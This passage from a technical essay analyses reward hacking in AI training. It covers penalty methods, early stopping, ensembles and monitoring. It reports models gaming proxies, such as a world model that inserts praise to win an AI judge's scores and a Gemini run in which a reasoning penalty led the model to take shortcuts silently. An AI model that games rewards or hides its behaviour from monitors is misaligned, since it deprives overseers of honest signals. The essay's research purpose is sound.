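| 0.5 | 0% | 20% | 80% | 8.59 | 5.61 |

The proxy reward rises all the way down the table. Quality peaks when β is a little over 2, and at 0.5 it is lower than before training. A developer who sees only the proxy reward can't tell which β gives the best quality. A β that worked in one run may fail in another, because doubling every score halves the effect of a given β. Even a well-chosen β gives little protection once a policy has nearly stopped answering.

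Developers can also stop training early. This assumes that quality rises before it falls, and that someone measures it often enough to catch the peak. Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, trained a 4-billion-parameter agent to gain administrator rights on test machines, where a program can check success. They tried four rewards for 1,000 steps each. Every 100 steps, they ran the agent 100 times on machines with settings it had not met in training. The table shows how often it succeeded within 20 rounds, where a round is one call to the model and the commands that follow:

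| Reward | Chosen step | Success at that step | Success at step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 200 | 88% | 83% |
| Success, with a bonus for few rounds | 400 | 90% | 75% |
| Success, with a bonus for low running cost | 300 | 90% | 87% |
| Success, with both bonuses | 200 | 87% | 79% |

Success on the training machines stayed high throughout, so the training curve gave no reason to stop. Normann and colleagues interpret the decline as overfitting to the training scenarios, which early stopping also limits. But measuring the decline from the best of ten noisy results exaggerates it. An agent with a constant success rate of 85% would typically score about 90% in the best of ten such tests. The falls of 3 and 5 points could therefore be due to chance, but a fall of 15 points is hard to explain that way.

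Laidlaw and colleagues propose a penalty that compares how often the agent and the reference policy reach a given state and take a given action there. The usual KL penalty compares their choices in each situation, but small differences in choices can add up. In a simulator of diabetes treatment where the proxy favoured saving money on insulin, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference policy's actions, while the patient's blood sugar moved far outside the healthy range. The proposed penalty also replaces KL with the chi-squared divergence, χ², which is the average ratio of the agent's frequency to the reference policy's, minus 1.

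The proposal rests on a theorem. If r is the correlation between proxy and true reward under the reference policy, and each σ is a standard deviation under that policy, then

gain in true reward / σ_true ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy reward / σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

When the right-hand side is above zero, true reward must have risen. For the three-reply assistant, r is 0.88. If training removes the brief replies and leaves 76% full replies and 24% padded ones, the theorem guarantees that quality rises by at least 0.63, and it actually rises by 0.69. If the assistant always pads, the theorem rules out only losses above 1.67, and the actual loss is 1.60.

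The new penalty is much harsher than KL on outputs that the reference model almost never produces. In the first section's example, the KL penalty for making a string of gibberish common was nearly 13 times the penalty for making long replies common. With the square root of χ², the ratio is about 530. A developer can therefore block gibberish with a weaker penalty, but the square root of χ², like KL, does little against ordinary padding.

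Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in five settings. Two of them have not come up yet. In the pandemic simulator, the proxy ignored the political cost of restrictions. In the tomato-watering task, a robot earned extra proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, where every plant appeared to be watered. The table gives true reward, with traffic and glucose in thousands:

| Setting | No penalty | Reference policy | KL on actions | χ² on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
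|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −57.38 | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −29.57 | −12.26 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −599.0 | −72.6 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 2.35 | 5.86 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 9.16 | 16.37 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

Every penalty prevented the worst failures, but in the glucose task only the penalties that included states improved on the reference policy. In the language-model test, a whole reply counts as one action, so there are no later states to compare and the penalties differ only in whether they use KL or χ². The advantage of χ² over KL was smaller than the spread between training runs. The method may therefore be more useful for agents that take many steps than for chatbots.

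These results also make all the penalties look better than they would in practice. Each figure comes from the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, and a developer who can't measure true reward couldn't choose it that way. Penalties on states also need an extra network to estimate the divergence, because no direct formula exists for it.

Developers often train a model first on a fixed set of preferences and then on its own new replies. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pessimism's Paradox* that keeping the model closer to its starting point in the first stage makes gaming worse in the second. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO at β values of 0.31, 1 and 2.38, where a higher β keeps the model closer to its starting point. They then trained each version on the average score of three small reward models and used accuracy on school mathematics as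 the measure of true quality. To measure damage, they compared the proxy score and accuracy, each relative to its starting value, and added up the gap over the steps where the proxy was ahead. The totals were 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8, in order of increasing β.

This evidence is weak. With three conditions, chance would produce this order one time in six. The second-stage penalty also grew with β, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the first-stage penalty. The gap was negative for most of training and reached −3 million in the least cautious run, which suggests that Sahoo and colleagues were dividing by starting values close to zero. They argue that cautious training narrows the range of replies, but the three models had almost the same variety before the second stage. Their proof sketch also implies the opposite, that a higher β preserves more variety. The claim should be tested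 with more values of β and a fixed second-stage penalty.

### Improving the score

A developer can average several reward models to reduce the errors that the models don't share. Suppose the variance of a model's errors equals the variance of quality, so that a reply scoring 4 has an expected quality of 2, as in the example of regressional Goodhart. If three models with independent errors give a reply an average score of 4, its expected quality is 3. If half of the error variance is common to all the models, the expected quality is only 2.4, and adding more models can't raise it above 2.67. This limit matters because models that learn from the same raters probably share errors.

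Disagreement within an ensemble can also be a warning sign. Suppose three models score one reply 9, 9 and 3, and another 6, 6 and 6. The average favours the first reply, 7 to 6, but using the lowest score penalises disagreement and favours the second, 6 to 3. But if all three models overrate padding, they will all score a padded reply highly, and there will be no disagreement to reveal the error. Sahoo and colleagues used the plain average, so their experiment doesn't test ensembles that penalise disagreement.

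Another option is to combine an AI judge's score with a rule that a program can check. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes a model that predicts what a computer will show after an agent's next action, such as the output of a command. An AI judge scored each prediction from 1 to 5 on five criteria. The model learned to insert praise into its predictions, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". For some examples, a program could also mark the prediction as pass or fail. The team scaled both scores to a maximum of 25 and combined them with a weighting of 9 to 1 in favour of the judge.

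If that ratio is a weighting within a single score, passing the program's check is worth 2.5 points, and raising all five criteria by one mark is worth 4.5. Praise that raised the judge's marks by an average of 0.6 per criterion would then outweigh a failed check. The team also told the judge to require an exact match for predictable content, where praise earns nothing, and hid the model's reasoning from the judge. These two changes may have helped as much as the anchor did.

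A judge can give inaccurate scores even when it has an accurate reference. The Qwen Team also tried showing the judge the real output and asking which of two predictions was closer to it. Training was slow, partly because the judge's preferences were unstable when both predictions were plausible. In another version, the judge decided whether a prediction could have come from a real computer. It rejected so many good predictions that the model barely learned.

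With a complete list of exploits, a developer can correct a proxy exactly. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a small simulated room with four units of dirt. A robot can take dirt to a bin or hide it under a rug, and a cheap sensor rewards both. A robot that learned from the sensor alone hid two units and delivered none. Osei then charged the robot for each unit it hid or was still carrying at the end. Dirt that disappears from the sensor's view must be in the bin, under a rug or in the robot's hands, so

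gain in sensor score = units delivered + units charged for

The penalty therefore equals the gap between proxy and true reward. With the penalty, the robot delivered two units and picked up a third that it never delivered. Some of its sensor score was therefore still false, although Osei describes the gaming as eliminated. The robot also had longer training and demonstrations of honest cleaning, so the penalty may not account for all of the improvement. Osei tested only one room layout, and nobody can list every way to fool a reward model.

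Adding a sensible term to a sound reward can also lower an agent's success rate. Normann and colleagues gave a bonus for using few rounds, but only to successful runs, so every success still earned more than every failure. At the chosen training steps, the agent with this bonus succeeded within five rounds 80% of the time, compared with 50% for the agent without either bonus. But by step 1,000, its success within 20 rounds was 75% instead of 83%. Adding the same bonus to the reward for low running cost lowered success from 87% to 79%. Agents with the bonus often tried familiar exploits before looking for evidence that they would work. Normann and colleagues suggest that this shortcut helped in training but transferred poorly to new machines.

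Each 8-point gap is only about 1.4 standard errors, although chance is a less likely explanation because the gap appeared twice. The bonus for low running cost did no visible harm, but it could add at most 0.1 to the reward, while the bonus for few rounds could add almost 1. The two bonuses may therefore have had different effects because of their weights.

### Watching for divergence

A held-out measure, which plays no part in training, is useful only if its errors differ from the proxy's. For qualities that no program can check, developers can collect fresh human ratings, but detecting small changes takes many ratings. If raters truly prefer the new model 55% of the time, a developer needs nearly 800 comparisons to have an 80% chance of distinguishing this from an even split. More ratings don't help if the raters share the proxy's faults, as the hurried people in Wen and colleagues' experiment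 did.

Raters who use AI may not provide an independent check. *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* (Wright, 2026) reports a study in which 86% of participants followed Claude's advice, but only a small fraction acknowledged its role in their decisions. If raters rely on a model in the same way, they may unknowingly pass on its errors.

A second automatic measure takes fewer resources and can run at every checkpoint, but it becomes less useful each time a developer uses it to choose a checkpoint or a reward. The choice favours options that the measure scores too highly, as in the best-of-ten example above. Normann and colleagues therefore chose their reward and checkpoint on one set of machines and kept a separate benchmark for the final test.

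Monitoring a deployed system can reveal problems that tests miss, such as the needless questions asked by Cursor's Composer, if someone tracks the right quantity. Random reviews find common failures but easily miss rare ones. If a failure affects one request in 1,000, a random review of 300 requests has a 74% chance of missing it. Reviewers would need to check about 3,000 requests to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

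Training a model against what a monitor detects can make the problem harder to detect. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The accompanying safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Google, 2026), gives the results in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Over the course of training, language about shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. But signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

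Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silently. If the total rose by the same 26%, it took 126 at the end, about 46 of them silently. The number it mentioned then fell from 89 to about 80, so someone who counted the suspicious language would have seen an improvement while the behaviour got worse.

An agent can avoid a penalty on a visible sign of a behaviour by stopping the behaviour or by no longer showing the sign. Dropping the sign is often easier, because the agent keeps the reward that the shortcut earns. The penalty also makes monitoring less reliable, since later readers of the reasoning will find fewer shortcuts there. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline in mentions. The run was small and did not produce a released model, so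 the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. Google cites the run as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, makes a similar argument about penalties for breaking safety rules. Suppose breaking a rule raises an agent's chance of success from 40% to 90%, success gives a reward of 1, and a detected violation brings a penalty of 2. The violation adds 0.5 to the expected reward and subtracts 2 times the chance of detection, so it increases the expected reward whenever that chance is below 25%. More training can then make the agent better at avoiding detection. Baum accepts that a better monitor helps but argues that it leaves this incentive in place.

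This is an analysis of incentives, and a higher penalty did reduce cheating overall in the *Countdown-Code* experiments. A penalty is more likely to work when the detector checks for the cheating itself, such as a solution written to pass only the visible tests, than when it checks the reasoning for an admission.

### Better measurement or weaker optimisation

Developers with limited time have to choose between improving the score and working on restraints. The main argument for improving the score is that restraints hold back good changes along with bad ones. In Laidlaw and colleagues' pandemic simulator, the best penalty of any kind raised true reward from −12.26 to −10.24, about a fifth of the improvement achieved by training on the true reward. Developers also need some measure of quality to choose how strong a restraint should be, so poor measurement weakens both approaches.

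Restraints can work against faults that nobody has identified. Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem requires only a correlation between the score and true quality, which a developer could estimate by having experts grade a sample of the starting model's replies. A more accurate score may only postpone the problem. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train a language model on the larger reward model that stood in for true quality, because they found that a model could game that one too with enough optimisation. Improving the evaluator as the policy improves may not solve this either. Wang and colleagues warn that the two often end up with the same blind spots.

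An experiment could test whether improving the score achieves more than limiting optimisation against it. Researchers would train the same starting model on an ordinary score and an improved one, each with several strengths of KL penalty, and have independent experts grade the results throughout. If quality peaked higher with the improved score, better measurement would have achieved something that restraint could not. If the peaks were equal and the improved score only delayed the decline, stopping early on the ordinary score would have worked as well. Gao and colleagues' results favour better measurement, since quality peaked higher with larger proxy models, but they measured quality with another reward model.

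Repeating the experiment with more capable policies would show whether the advantage lasts. If those policies reached the decline sooner on the same score, developers would have to keep improving the score just to maintain quality, and restraints would matter more.

Researchers would also need to know what caused each decline. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework could help separate faults in the score from effects of the training algorithm, such as the extra length from GRPO's loss.
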